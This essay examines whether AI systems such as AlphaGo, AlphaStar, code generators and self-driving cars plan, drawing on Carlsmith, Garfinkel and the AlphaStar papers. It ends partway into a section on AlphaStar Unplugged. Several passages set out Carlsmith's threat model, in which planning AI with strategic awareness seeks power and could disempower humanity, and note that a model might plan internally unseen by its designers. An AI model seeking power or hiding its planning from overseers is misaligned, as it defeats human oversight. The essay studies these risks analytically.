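# Whether AI systems that write code, play StarCraft and drive cars plan ahead

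## What does it mean to say that a system plans?

Planning means using a model of the world to work out what different actions would lead to, and choosing those with better outcomes. A traveller plans when she compares two trains before buying a ticket, and a chess program plans when it tries out moves on an internal board. It is an open question whether many other AI systems plan, including those that play fast strategy games, drive cars through traffic and write software. People plan when they do these things, but a machine may get the same result in some other way.

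In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith cautioned against assuming that an AI system must have a certain ability because humans use that ability to do the same task. Such claims are common, but his impression was that they have a poor track record, and he offered coding, StarCraft and driving as possible examples. Checking whether he was right requires a definition of planning and a way to test for it.

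### A habit and a plan

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a pharmacy. The route over the bridge takes 10 minutes and the ring road takes 14. However the robot works inside, it has a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. In current systems the policy is often a neural network, which is made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Training changes the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model, a neural network that writes text, makes one forward pass for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

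Engineers could train the policy by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving the robot a map. They would let it drive, reward it for quick deliveries and adjust the weights to make turns that led to reward more likely. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes model-free from model-based learning by whether the learner uses a transition model, p(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. One common model-free method learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest value. If each minute counts as −1 reward, then at the depot gate Q(bridge) = −10 and Q(ring road) = −14, so the robot turns towards the bridge.

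A second robot has a world model, which is an internal representation of how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. In this case the model is a road map with driving times. At the gate, the robot runs a search, an explicit procedure that tries out possible sequences of actions in the model and compares the results. It finds that the route over the bridge takes 10 minutes and the other takes 14, so it turns towards the bridge. The first robot makes the same turn, so someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell them apart.

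Then a message arrives overnight that the bridge is shut. The robot with the map deletes one link, searches again and takes the ring road on the first trip of the morning. The other robot has nothing that connects the message to the turn, so it drives five minutes to the barrier, five minutes back and 14 round the ring road, 24 in all. If its learning rule moves the stored number a tenth of the way towards each new result, its estimate for the bridge route rises from 10 minutes to 11.4, 12.7, 13.8 and 14.8 over four wasted trips. The estimate is then above the ring road's 14 minutes, so the robot changes its route on the fifth trip.

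Psychologists study much the same contrast in people, under names such as habitual and goal-directed control. A 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describes model-based choice as slow and computationally demanding but able to find good actions in states the agent has never encountered, and model-free choice as fast but dependent on past experience. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, because K options at each of N steps make K^N sequences. Three options at each of ten steps make 59,049. One remedy the review describes, "plan-until-habit", is to look ahead a few steps and then use a stored estimate of how good the resulting position is. So finding a good deal of habit in a system doesn't rule out planning.

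### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith uses the term "agentic planning" for making and executing plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. His central examples are the thinking people do when they arrange a trip from New York to San Francisco and take it, or work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cut it down. He divides this thinking into (a) using a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, and (b) selecting the actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

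Carlsmith asks only that a system do something "close enough" to both (a) and (b) to justify the predictions one would make by assuming that it does them. It does not need a separate component for each, and people dispute whether even humans work that way. Nobody needs to have written the objectives down as a formula, the system need not plan all the time, and it may be hard for an observer to tell whether it plans. AlphaGo, the Go program from the company DeepMind, meets this standard, but thermostats and balls rolling downhill do not. Carlsmith considered it unclear whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, meet it.

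Whether a system counts as a planner depends on what "close enough" means, and specifically on how wide a range of situations the predictions have to cover. The two robots justify the same predictions on every ordinary day but different ones on the day the bridge shuts. Carlsmith doesn't fix that range. He does point out that all complex thought, including planning a trip, consists of many small if-then steps, each like the reflex of pulling a hand off a hot stove. A network full of if-thens therefore isn't necessarily limited to reflexes.

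### AlphaGo with and without its search

Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, defined planning more narrowly. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, planning is a process that improves a system's policy using an internal simulation, where ordinary learning would use real experience. A planner must therefore be able to get better at some tasks without new experience. For example, someone who has to run a series of errands immediately may take an inefficient route, but will probably find a better one if she first has a few minutes to think. Garfinkel could not see how a feedforward network with frozen weights would meet this condition, because the signal passes through it once, without loops, and waiting longer does not change the output. He was more open to the idea that recurrent networks could meet it. In these networks the state at one step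 feeds into the next, so extra steps might work like extra time to think.

AlphaGo is a good test case because it can play in both ways. The simplest version is its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The network can play Go on its own by always making the move with the highest probability.

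The full program adds Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move with the largest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's initial probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus is therefore large for moves that look promising and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program runs the network once to evaluate it, then updates the averages along the path. In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds. After the simulations, it favours the moves that the search tried most often.

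The program clearly meets both of Carlsmith's conditions. It applies the rules of Go to moves that nobody has made yet, which is (a), and it steers towards those that turn out well, which is (b). The search also makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale and the network with search at 5,185. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four, and a gap this large implies that the network alone would win fewer than ten games in a million against the network with search.

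Yet the bare network still plays well. Its rating is only 89 points below that of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the original AlphaGo's policy network, also playing without search, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. A system that does not explicitly look ahead can therefore beat one that does, so strength of play is a poor guide to whether a system searches.

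Garfinkel went further and held that, with enough experience, a version of AlphaGo without any planning could match the standard one. The Go results partly support him. AlphaGo Zero's network learned largely by imitating the results of its own searches, so it is not a clean example of learning without planning. Liu and Wang removed search from training as well. After five months of self-play, their network, QZero, settled at 5 dan on an online platform, which they put at an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, but they are comparing it with AlphaGo's network playing without search, which is rated about 2,200. Top professionals are rated 3,600 to 3,800. Model-free learning can therefore produce a strong Go player, but these results don't show that it can replace search at the top level at a practical cost.

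Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel was asking how a policy comes about, while he himself was asking what the policy does when it runs. He wrote that a feedforward network with fixed weights could in principle run something like simulations of its possible actions during a forward pass and use the results to determine its output. He would call that planning even though the overall mapping from inputs to outputs never changes.

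In further discussion with Carlsmith, Garfinkel conceded that this was conceivable on a looser notion of planning, but thought it would take a great many layers, far more than eight. Looking ahead involves steps that depend on earlier steps, and a forward pass has only as many sequential steps as the network has layers. The original AlphaGo network had 13 layers, according to *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), and the larger AlphaGo Zero network had 79, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). That leaves room for some lookahead but doesn't show that the networks do any. Researchers have since looked inside game-playing networks to find out.

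Carlsmith seems to be right in principle. A loop that runs a fixed number of times is equivalent to a longer sequence of steps without a loop. A big enough feedforward network could therefore carry out AlphaGo's search, simulation by simulation, with the same intermediate results, and it would be odd to say that the network wasn't planning. Garfinkel does identify a very good symptom of planning, because a system that improves when it has longer to think is doing more at the moment of decision than looking up a stored answer.

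Carlsmith and Garfinkel also care about planning for different reasons, which partly explains why their views differ. Carlsmith wants to know whether a system models the effects of its actions, because such a system could notice that gaining power would serve its objectives. Garfinkel worries, among other things, that a policy could change a great deal through internal simulation, without the visible failed attempts that trial and error would produce.

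### Plans on the page and plans in the network

Unlike Go programs, language models can write plans down, so "planning" in a language model can mean three different abilities.

A model can write a plan without engaging in agentic planning. Carlsmith's example is a system like GPT-3 completing a prompt that introduces an excellent business plan. The resulting plan may be good, but the system doesn't write it in order to choose its own actions and promote its own objectives. It may simply have seen many business plans and written the sort of text that usually comes next.

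A system can also follow a written plan. A coding agent (a language model with access to tools such as a file editor) may keep a list of steps in a file and work through them. The list guides the agent as a recipe guides a cook, who may follow it without considering what would happen if she left out the eggs. Someone or something chose those steps for their results, perhaps the model a minute earlier or a programmer whose work was in its training data.

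Latent planning is planning that happens in a network's activations, the numbers that its units take on during a forward pass. A model could plan this way without writing anything down, and it could also write an elaborate plan without any latent planning.

Planning that a model writes out in text can still be real planning by the system as a whole. Suppose a model writes out three ways to fix a bug, predicts in text what each would break, and then carries out the one that does the least damage. It has compared the outcomes over hundreds of forward passes, and no single pass need contain the whole comparison. Carlsmith explicitly allows for planners whose parts do not plan. He imagines a company's strategy coming from one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their earnings and a third that judges whether they are legal. AlphaGo has a somewhat similar structure, with a network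 that evaluates positions and a search that looks ahead. It is therefore useful to ask which part of a system someone means when they say that it plans.

### Four tests

Planning is an internal process, and Kuperwajs and colleagues call it inherently unobservable even in humans. Researchers have to infer it, and they commonly use four kinds of evidence.

Researchers can test Garfinkel's condition by holding a system's weights fixed, varying its thinking time and checking whether its choices improve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the open-source Go program KataGo at a rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. It estimates that simulating eight continuations per move adds roughly 325 points and that simulating 512 adds 1,762, which takes KataGo more than 600 points above the best human. Between those two settings, each doubling of the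 search adds about 240 points. Since the weights never change, the gain has to come from computation at the time of the move.

This kind of improvement does not show what the computation is. A routine that finds square roots by successive approximation also gets more accurate with every round, but it does not predict the consequences of anything. We know that KataGo's extra work is search because programmers wrote the search. When a language model answers better after a longer stretch of written reasoning, someone still has to examine what the reasoning does. A lack of improvement is also ambiguous. The robot with the map gains nothing from an extra hour at the gate because it has only two routes to compare, and a single forward pass has no thinking time to vary.

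The second test, illustrated by the closed bridge, is to change the goal or the world, tell the system, and see whether its behaviour adapts on the first attempt. This comes nearest to Carlsmith's standard, since it checks whether assuming that the system plans still predicts its behaviour when assuming that it follows a habit does not. The test only works if the change is new to the system. If the trainers had closed the bridge one day in ten and sent the message each time, the model-free robot would have learned to take the ring road whenever the message arrived, and it would pass without a map. A fairer test would close a street that was never closed in training, or send the robot to a new address. It can be very hard to establish that anything is new to a language model trained on much of the internet.

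Psychologists have already faced this problem with the "two-step task", in which a first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and a second choice may then bring a reward. Unlike a simple model-free learner, a planner takes into account whether the reward came by the usual path or the rare one. People's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that later researchers have questioned whether either pattern reveals how a person chose, because more sophisticated model-free learning might produce the planner's pattern, and a planner with a wrong idea of the task might produce the model-free one. The second confusion can arise with the robots too, since the planning robot drives to the barrier like the other one if the message never reaches the map.

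A third approach is to test whether a system's future actions can be read from its activations. Researchers usually do this by training a probe, a small model that extracts a piece of information from a larger network's activations. They might record the activations of the robot's network at the depot gate over a thousand trips and train a probe to predict which way the robot will turn six junctions later. Neuroscientists have similarly decoded positions in space from activity in the rat hippocampus. When a rat pauses at a choice point in a maze, the decoded positions sweep forward along the paths it could take, and these sweeps correspond closely to where the rat then goes.

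A probe can predict a later action even if the network doesn't represent the future. If the habit robot always turns left after the bridge, its position at the gate already determines that turn, so a probe can predict the turn from the position. Researchers therefore compare the result with that of a probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network of the same shape. Even a probe that clearly beats those baselines shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be present in a form that such a small model can't detect.

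The fourth test, causal intervention, checks whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes. The experimenter finds the pattern that represents arriving by the bridge, replaces it with the pattern for arriving by the ring road, and checks which way the robot turns at the gate. She also makes random edits of the same size, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any network's output. If the robot's turn changes to match the specific edit but is unaffected by the random ones, the network's representation of the future is helping to produce its present action.

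That is strong evidence, but it doesn't quite establish planning in Carlsmith's sense. A network that settled on a destination by habit and then steered toward it would respond to the edit in the same way, without comparing alternatives. To test for (b), the experimenter has to change a represented outcome and leave the represented action alone. For example, she could raise the bridge's driving time inside the network from 10 minutes to 20 and change nothing else. If the robot then takes the ring road, with no barrier in sight and no further training, it is choosing its route by the consequences.

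## Why were code, StarCraft and driving expected to need planning or broad understanding?

Carlsmith's three examples come from a part of his report about what developers will have reason to build. The report, drafted in April 2021, examines an argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. The systems that worry him engage in agentic planning and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning the models they plan with are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

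Even if developers can build systems that plan, they might not want to. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require agentic planning, at least at current levels of performance. Perhaps most valuable tasks will turn out the same way. He expects otherwise mainly because planning is so useful, especially in a complex and novel environment with few chances for trial and error. A company, for example, can't launch a product a thousand times to find the version that sells. If many valuable tasks need planning, people who only want the tasks done will end up paying for systems that plan. Carlsmith writes that he would be substantially comforted to learn that such systems are not uniquely useful.

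A good deal therefore depends on which tasks need planning, and it is here that he urges caution.

### What Carlsmith doubted

Carlsmith says that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI systems that do X will need Y" have a "quite poor" track record. He doesn't list the failures, but he gives a reason to expect them, which is that the pressures that shape AI systems may be very different from those that shaped human evolution.

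He also mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter. Someone who reasoned only from the usefulness of planning might conclude that a squirrel foresees the winter and prepares for it. But natural selection could have produced the habit in animals that foresee nothing, simply because the ones that buried nuts were more likely to survive. (Carlsmith regards it as unclear how much planning goes into many animal behaviours.)

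Two of his three AI examples, writing complex code and playing StarCraft, concern high-level planning. He says only that it is unclear whether systems like GPT-3 and AlphaStar do it. The third, driving, concerns big-picture understanding of what is going on. He is more definite about this one, writing that current self-driving cars don't have much of it.

Earlier in the same report, Carlsmith lists various self-driving cars, alongside AlphaGo, as agentic planners, so driving is not an example of a task that machines do without planning. As he understood it, the cars combine route planning like that of Google Maps, which relies on a fairly impoverished model of the world, with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road. He thought neither was broad enough to answer a question such as what would happen if the car had more computing power, though he added that he hadn't investigated this.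 A system can plan while understanding little. The delivery robot with the road map, for example, compares routes without understanding what a pharmacy is.

To show that a task doesn't need an ability, one needs a system that does the task without it. Carlsmith offers only the cars as such a system, and he is less confident about AlphaStar and the code-writing models. Those might turn out to plan, in which case the people who expected planning would have been right about them. In 2021, he could say only that their success at the task hadn't settled whether they plan.

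### What people expected at the time

The expectation is easiest to document for StarCraft, a game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy everything the opponent has built. The 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, by Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, introduced software for training AI systems on the game and described StarCraft as combining fast small actions with "the need for high-level planning and execution". A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and players usually see only the parts of the map where they have units. An early decision about which units to build may not pay off until the armies meet much later.

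StarCraft also offers too many options for a simple search to work. Vinyals and colleagues estimated that a player chooses among roughly 10^8 possible actions at a time. Their own agents acted about 180 times a minute, or some 3,600 times in a 20-minute game. Searching every sequence of just two actions would mean considering 10^16 sequences to look less than a second ahead. Human players avoid this by thinking in larger units, such as setting up a second base and then attacking from the air. It was natural to suppose that a program would have to do something similar, with one level of decision-making for the strategy and another for the clicks.

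Early results in StarCraft were consistent with this expectation. Standard reinforcement learning agents played small practice scenarios about as well as a novice, but they made no significant progress on the full game. Amateurs could beat the best existing StarCraft programs. Much of the earlier research had dealt with one part of the game at a time, such as the order in which to construct buildings or the control of units in combat, and Vinyals and colleagues knew of no attempt to learn the whole game end to end.

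Part of the difficulty that Vinyals and colleagues described, however, lies in learning the game rather than playing it. They wrote of "delayed credit assignment", the problem of working out which of thousands of earlier actions led to a win. For example, if building an extra factory in the second minute tends to win the game in the fifteenth, training has to connect the two events, which may take an enormous number of games. After that, the policy can build the factory out of habit, much as the squirrel buries its nuts. A long delay between an action and its payoff makes model-free learning harder, but it doesn't show that the trained player looks ahead. Vinyals and colleagues also did not claim that a program would need a separate planning component.

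For code, Carlsmith refers readers to a video, starting at 28:14, without naming it in the text. It is probably a recording from Microsoft's Build developer conference in May 2020, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a system that wrote code from English instructions. VentureBeat (2020) put the presentation at about 28:30, and the blogger dmm (2020), in *OpenAI code generation breakthrough*, put the demonstration at about 29:00. dmm also said that OpenAI had trained the system on a large part of GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

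The blogger thought it was an important milestone, though not yet an artificial junior software engineer. A commenter on the post was less impressed and wrote, "It has nothing to do with programming." According to the commenter, the developers used a huge collection of code with English comments to "translate" from English to Python, then showed the public the examples that worked.

The commenter preserved the link between programming and human thought by denying that the system was programming. If people respond this way whenever a machine succeeds, no result could count against the claim that programming needs planning. The commenter did have a point, because writing a short function to match a description is a much smaller task than designing a large program, and perhaps only the larger task requires planning. People need to specify how much code must be written, and how good it must be,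 before they can say whether "writing code" requires a given ability.

The expectation is least well documented for driving. Carlsmith says that "one might have expected" driving to involve a lot of big-picture understanding, but he doesn't cite anyone who did. The reasoning was probably that drivers rely on general knowledge. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because she knows how children behave and that one may run after it, not because she learned a rule about balls. But a car could also slow down without that knowledge, if it braked for every moving object near the road or if its training included enough balls followed by children.

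### The earlier record in chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that some programs might beat everyone at chess, but that "they will be programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people and liable to get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes this prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. It was less strange then than it looks now, because the best chess programs of the mid-1970s played only like good amateurs.

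Davis was writing after the world champion Garry Kasparov had won a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He still considered the prediction thoroughly disproved, because Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone and had no general intelligence. It could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis wrote that it could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch in 1997, and Hofstadter later admitted that he had been wrong.

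Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them, which Deep Blue could not do in return. The inference from human chess held for a while, because Deep Blue's inability to abstract was a weakness that Kasparov could exploit. The rematch showed that the machine could win a match despite this weakness. Davis had allowed for this, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but it concerns what general intelligence adds outside chess, while Hofstadter's prediction was about what it takes to win at chess.

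People look ahead when they play chess, so one might have expected a strong chess program to look ahead too, and Deep Blue did. Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at Go. This inference about lookahead was fairly successful, while the more ambitious inference that a strong chess program would need general intelligence failed. One plausible explanation is that the game itself gives a reason to expect lookahead, because the value of a move depends on the replies to it. People expected general intelligence mostly because the only good players they knew were human, and humans can do many things besides play chess.

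The aims of AI developers probably made failures like Hofstadter's more common. In a profile of him excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), the journalist James Somers wrote that the field's goal had become getting machines to perform in any way possible, "with little regard for psychological plausibility". "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter asks in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, arguing that we learn nothing from it about how people play. If he is right, the way people think is also an unreliable guide to what a chess program needs.

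A few cases can't show how poor the whole track record is. Famous failures make good stories, while successful inferences, such as that a chess program has to keep track of where the pieces are, tend to go unrecorded because they seem too obvious to mention. Carlsmith's impression is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what a task requires, but it doesn't establish how likely any particular claim is to be wrong.

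### What "requires" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "requires". If "StarCraft requires planning" means that no possible system could play it well without planning, the claim is almost certainly false. In principle, an enormous table could list a good action for everything a player might have seen and done so far. A system that looked up its actions in the table would play well without planning, although whoever filled in the table might have planned a great deal. Nobody could build such a table, because with 10^8 options at a time, there are 10^24 ways to choose just a player's first three actions. The example therefore shows that playing well without planning is logically possible, but not whether real systems plan.

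More often, people mean that no system built by current methods could do the task without the ability. Such a claim can stop being true as methods improve. The failure of the 2017 agents on the full game of StarCraft was evidence about the methods and computing power in use at the time. People also disagreed about how much further existing methods could go. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes the idea that neural networks will get ever more intelligent as they get more computing power, and says it remained very unpopular even after GPT-3 drew some public notice. Anyone who rejected that idea had more reason to think that hard tasks would need some new component, such as a planner.

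Training might also produce the ability without any such component. In the discussion of *AlphaStar*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that causal reasoning is just another type of computation that training could eventually produce, so the big questions are how large the network has to be and whether it can learn by copying. Carlsmith also thinks that a system trained only to predict text could come to make and execute plans internally, and that its designers might be unable to tell. So even if a task requires planning, engineers may not have to build a planner on purpose.

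In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argues that a recognizably human AI would have to simulate the consequences of its actions, and that language models like GPT-4 will never be able to do this because they are static and feedforward, with no capacity to iterate. Newport infers a limit on what a system can become from its lack of an ability, whereas Carlsmith warned against inferring an ability from success at a task. Both inferences are only as good as their claims about what is required. Newport's premise about the architecture also fits a single forward pass better than a model that reasons in writing over many passes.

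Finally, "StarCraft requires planning" may be a loose way of saying that systems that plan will play better, or cost less to build for the same standard of play. A single strong player that doesn't plan would refute the claim that current methods can't play well without planning, but it wouldn't refute this weaker claim. To test the weaker claim, researchers have to compare systems with and without planning, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero.

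Carlsmith's argument about incentives depends only on the weaker claim that planning substantially helps with many tasks. He writes that many tasks seem to "require or substantially benefit from" planning and strategic awareness, and he counts it as an incentive to build planners even if they are just the cheapest way to get a task done. He compares this to people who will pay for tables when the only cheap material is flammable wood. They create an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Developers could therefore have good reason to build StarCraft programs that plan, even if AlphaStar turned out not to plan at all.

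If planning is helpful but not necessary in StarCraft, AlphaStar's strong play does not show that it plans, because it might play well without planning. To establish that it plans, one would have to show that its kind of training could not have produced such strong play any other way, or examine how the program chooses its actions.

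## Does AlphaStar plan when it plays StarCraft?

AlphaStar runs no search during a game. It chooses each action with a single forward pass through its neural network, using its current observations and its memory of the game so far, and runs another pass a fraction of a second later. If AlphaStar plans, the planning is latent and would have had to come from training, because DeepMind did not build it in.

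### What the game demands

A StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. Since most enemy units are hidden, the player has to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described a typical game as about ten minutes long, with tens of thousands of time steps and thousands of actions. A player may command hundreds of units. Because a single AlphaStar action can go to any subset of them, there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. (The 2017 estimate of 10^8 was for a different interface.)

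No StarCraft strategy is best against every opponent, just as no move in rock-paper-scissors is. An army of flying units may easily beat one player and lose to another. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of an early version of the system, lists "long term planning" among the game's challenges.

Search is difficult in StarCraft because there are so many options and because the result of an action also depends on an opponent who is mostly out of sight. Vinyals and colleagues describe their approach as "model free" and say that it avoids the problems search-based methods have with imperfect models.

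### How AlphaStar chooses an action

At each step the network receives a list of up to 512 units with their positions, health and other attributes, a map of 128 by 128 squares, and some general figures, such as the player's resources and the time. Separate parts of the network process these inputs and pass the results to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that can retain some information about what AlphaStar saw minutes ago. The program then chooses the parts of an action in order: what to do, how long to wait before looking again (about 370 milliseconds on average), which units should act and where. Each choice depends on the ones before it.

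DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22 percent. The network learned to predict each human action from what had happened so far in the game. It also received a summary of the player's strategy, called z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. If z describes an early air attack, the network learns to play as people do when preparing one. The researchers set z to zero in a tenth of cases, so the network also learned to play without it.

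Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A value function estimated how each game would end, and training made actions more likely when they led to better results than estimated. The value function is used only in training, so during a match AlphaStar has no separate component that rates positions the way AlphaGo Zero's network does for its search.

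Trial and error alone would have had little chance of finding good new strategies. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units might eventually do better with air units, but only after thousands of well-chosen actions, and using them clumsily makes it lose more often. The researchers therefore also used human play during reinforcement learning. In some games they gave the main agents a z taken from a human game and rewarded them for following it. They also penalised every agent for moving far from the imitation policy.

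The agents trained in what DeepMind calls a league. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every player in the league. Three main exploiters played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Copies of the agents, with their weights frozen, joined as opponents, and the league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

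Main agents played half of their games against past players, chosen to make the games useful. The chance of meeting a given player was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's probability of beating that player and p is a constant. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25 and one it beats 90 percent of the time gets 0.01, so the agent would meet the harder opponent 25 times as often.

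### The 2019 results

An early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. It played only Protoss on a single map, and it could see every visible unit without moving a camera. MaNa then beat a prototype that had to move the camera. For the full test in 2019, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use a camera, limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, and entered it anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

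The agents that had only imitated humans reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of human players and within the range of the players they had copied. After league training, the ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three are at Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, and above 99.8 percent of the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Roughly 180 of those players ranked higher.

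The imitation result shows how far a system can get by predicting what a person would do next, with no reward for winning. The people in the replays may have planned a great deal, and a network can copy the resulting actions without planning itself. But the easiest way to predict a planner's next move may be to work out part of the plan. We can't tell from the rating which of these happened.

League training then added more than 2,000 rating points, so the final program was not just an average of human players. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional quoted in DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, thought its strategies and style were "entirely its own". The final agents had no z to follow when they played on Battle.net, so they had to settle on their own openings. They could still have learned those openings as habits, since human strategies had shaped every stage of training. Vinyals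 and colleagues call their use of human data critical to the results.

The January announcement appears to make a much stronger claim, that the network predicts "the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game" after every frame. A program that did this would at least represent something like a plan. But the later paper describes a network that outputs only the current action, which includes how long to wait before the next one. The announcement's wording seems to be a loose description of a network that plays a long game one action at a time. Even if the program did forecast its own future actions, that would not show that it had compared them with alternatives.

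### What the sceptics saw in the games

The forum user orthonormal argued in 2019 that AlphaStar had superb control of its units but did not really do the strategic part of a strategy game. In orthonormal's view, it carried out a few solid openings for each race at Grandmaster level, but it reacted little to its opponent and lacked causal reasoning of the form "if I did this, they could do that, so I'd better do something else".

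According to orthonormal, training in the league served as a slow version of that reasoning. If a main agent often uses an early attack that leaves its base open, an exploiter eventually learns to strike the base. The main agent starts losing, and training replaces the attack with a safer one. The finished policy then avoids the mistake even if nothing in it represents the counterattack. Carlsmith's squirrels may bury nuts for a similar reason. If orthonormal is right, AlphaStar should be weak against strategies that no agent in the league discovered.

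Some of the mistakes in its games fit this account. In one game as Terran, AlphaStar trapped its own new units by building factories around them. It could have lifted a factory into the air to let them out, but it destroyed one instead and began rebuilding it before the units had left. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that AlphaStar had learned to put supply depots at the entrance to its base and raise them from the ground as a wall when attacked. In one game it left a gap in the wall and raised the depots after the enemy had come through.

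These games suggest that AlphaStar had learned which actions tend to go with winning, but not always what the actions were for. Destroying the factory makes sense only as a way of letting the units out, and rebuilding it right away defeats that purpose. One participant traced the replay to the middle of training, but that does not weaken the example much, because the agents at that stage already ranked in the top 0.5 percent of players. According to another reply, such an agent could still win despite some very odd decisions because it rarely forgets to build units and doesn't get distracted.

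A planner with a poor model of how units move past buildings could also trap its own army, so the mistake doesn't prove that AlphaStar wasn't planning. AlphaStar later won four games out of five against Serral, the 2018 world champion, but the score alone is little evidence of how it made its decisions. In the game it lost, as Terran, it kept building units suited to countering an early Zerg attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Orthonormal took the defeat as further evidence that AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning. But it might equally have been looking ahead with a model trained on a league in which Zerg agents seldom reached the late game.

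The claim that AlphaStar did not react to its opponents also needed correcting. One participant first wrote that it scouted for approaching units but not for enemy buildings, which reveal what is coming later. After hearing two members of the AlphaStar team discuss the games, the participant reported clear cases of it checking for particular buildings, although it scouted less well than it did other things. Either a rule such as "if this building is there, make that unit" or a forecast of the opponent's attack would be enough to produce this behaviour.

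Others objected to the theory behind the criticism. The earlier reply that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation came from this discussion. The participant who made it gave AlphaGo Zero's network as an example, and asked how playing well without search in positions it never saw during training differs from causal reasoning. Someone answered that the network had learned from examples produced by search, which AlphaStar never had. The first participant thought that this made learning faster, perhaps by a factor of ten, but did not produce a different kind of ability. Neither side had looked inside AlphaStar's network, so they were arguing only about what training could produce.

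The evidence on unusual tactics is mixed too. Vinyals and colleagues kept 17 strategies out of the league for testing, including an early attack with defensive cannons, and found that the main agents did better against them as training went on. Human players already used those strategies, so the replays may have covered them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the Battle.net games did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. A commenter described a streamer who beat AlphaStar seven games to three at the event where it played Serral, and who had largely worked out how to win by the end. AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn from those games as the streamer did.

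### Memory and search in AlphaStar Unplugged

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) provided more controlled evidence. In this DeepMind study, agents learned StarCraft only from recorded human games, using a dataset of about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22 percent. Every agent had to play all three races, and the researchers used a modified version of the 2019 architecture. Most experiments used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the human player's action. To measure strength quickly, the researchers played the agents against "very_hard", the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

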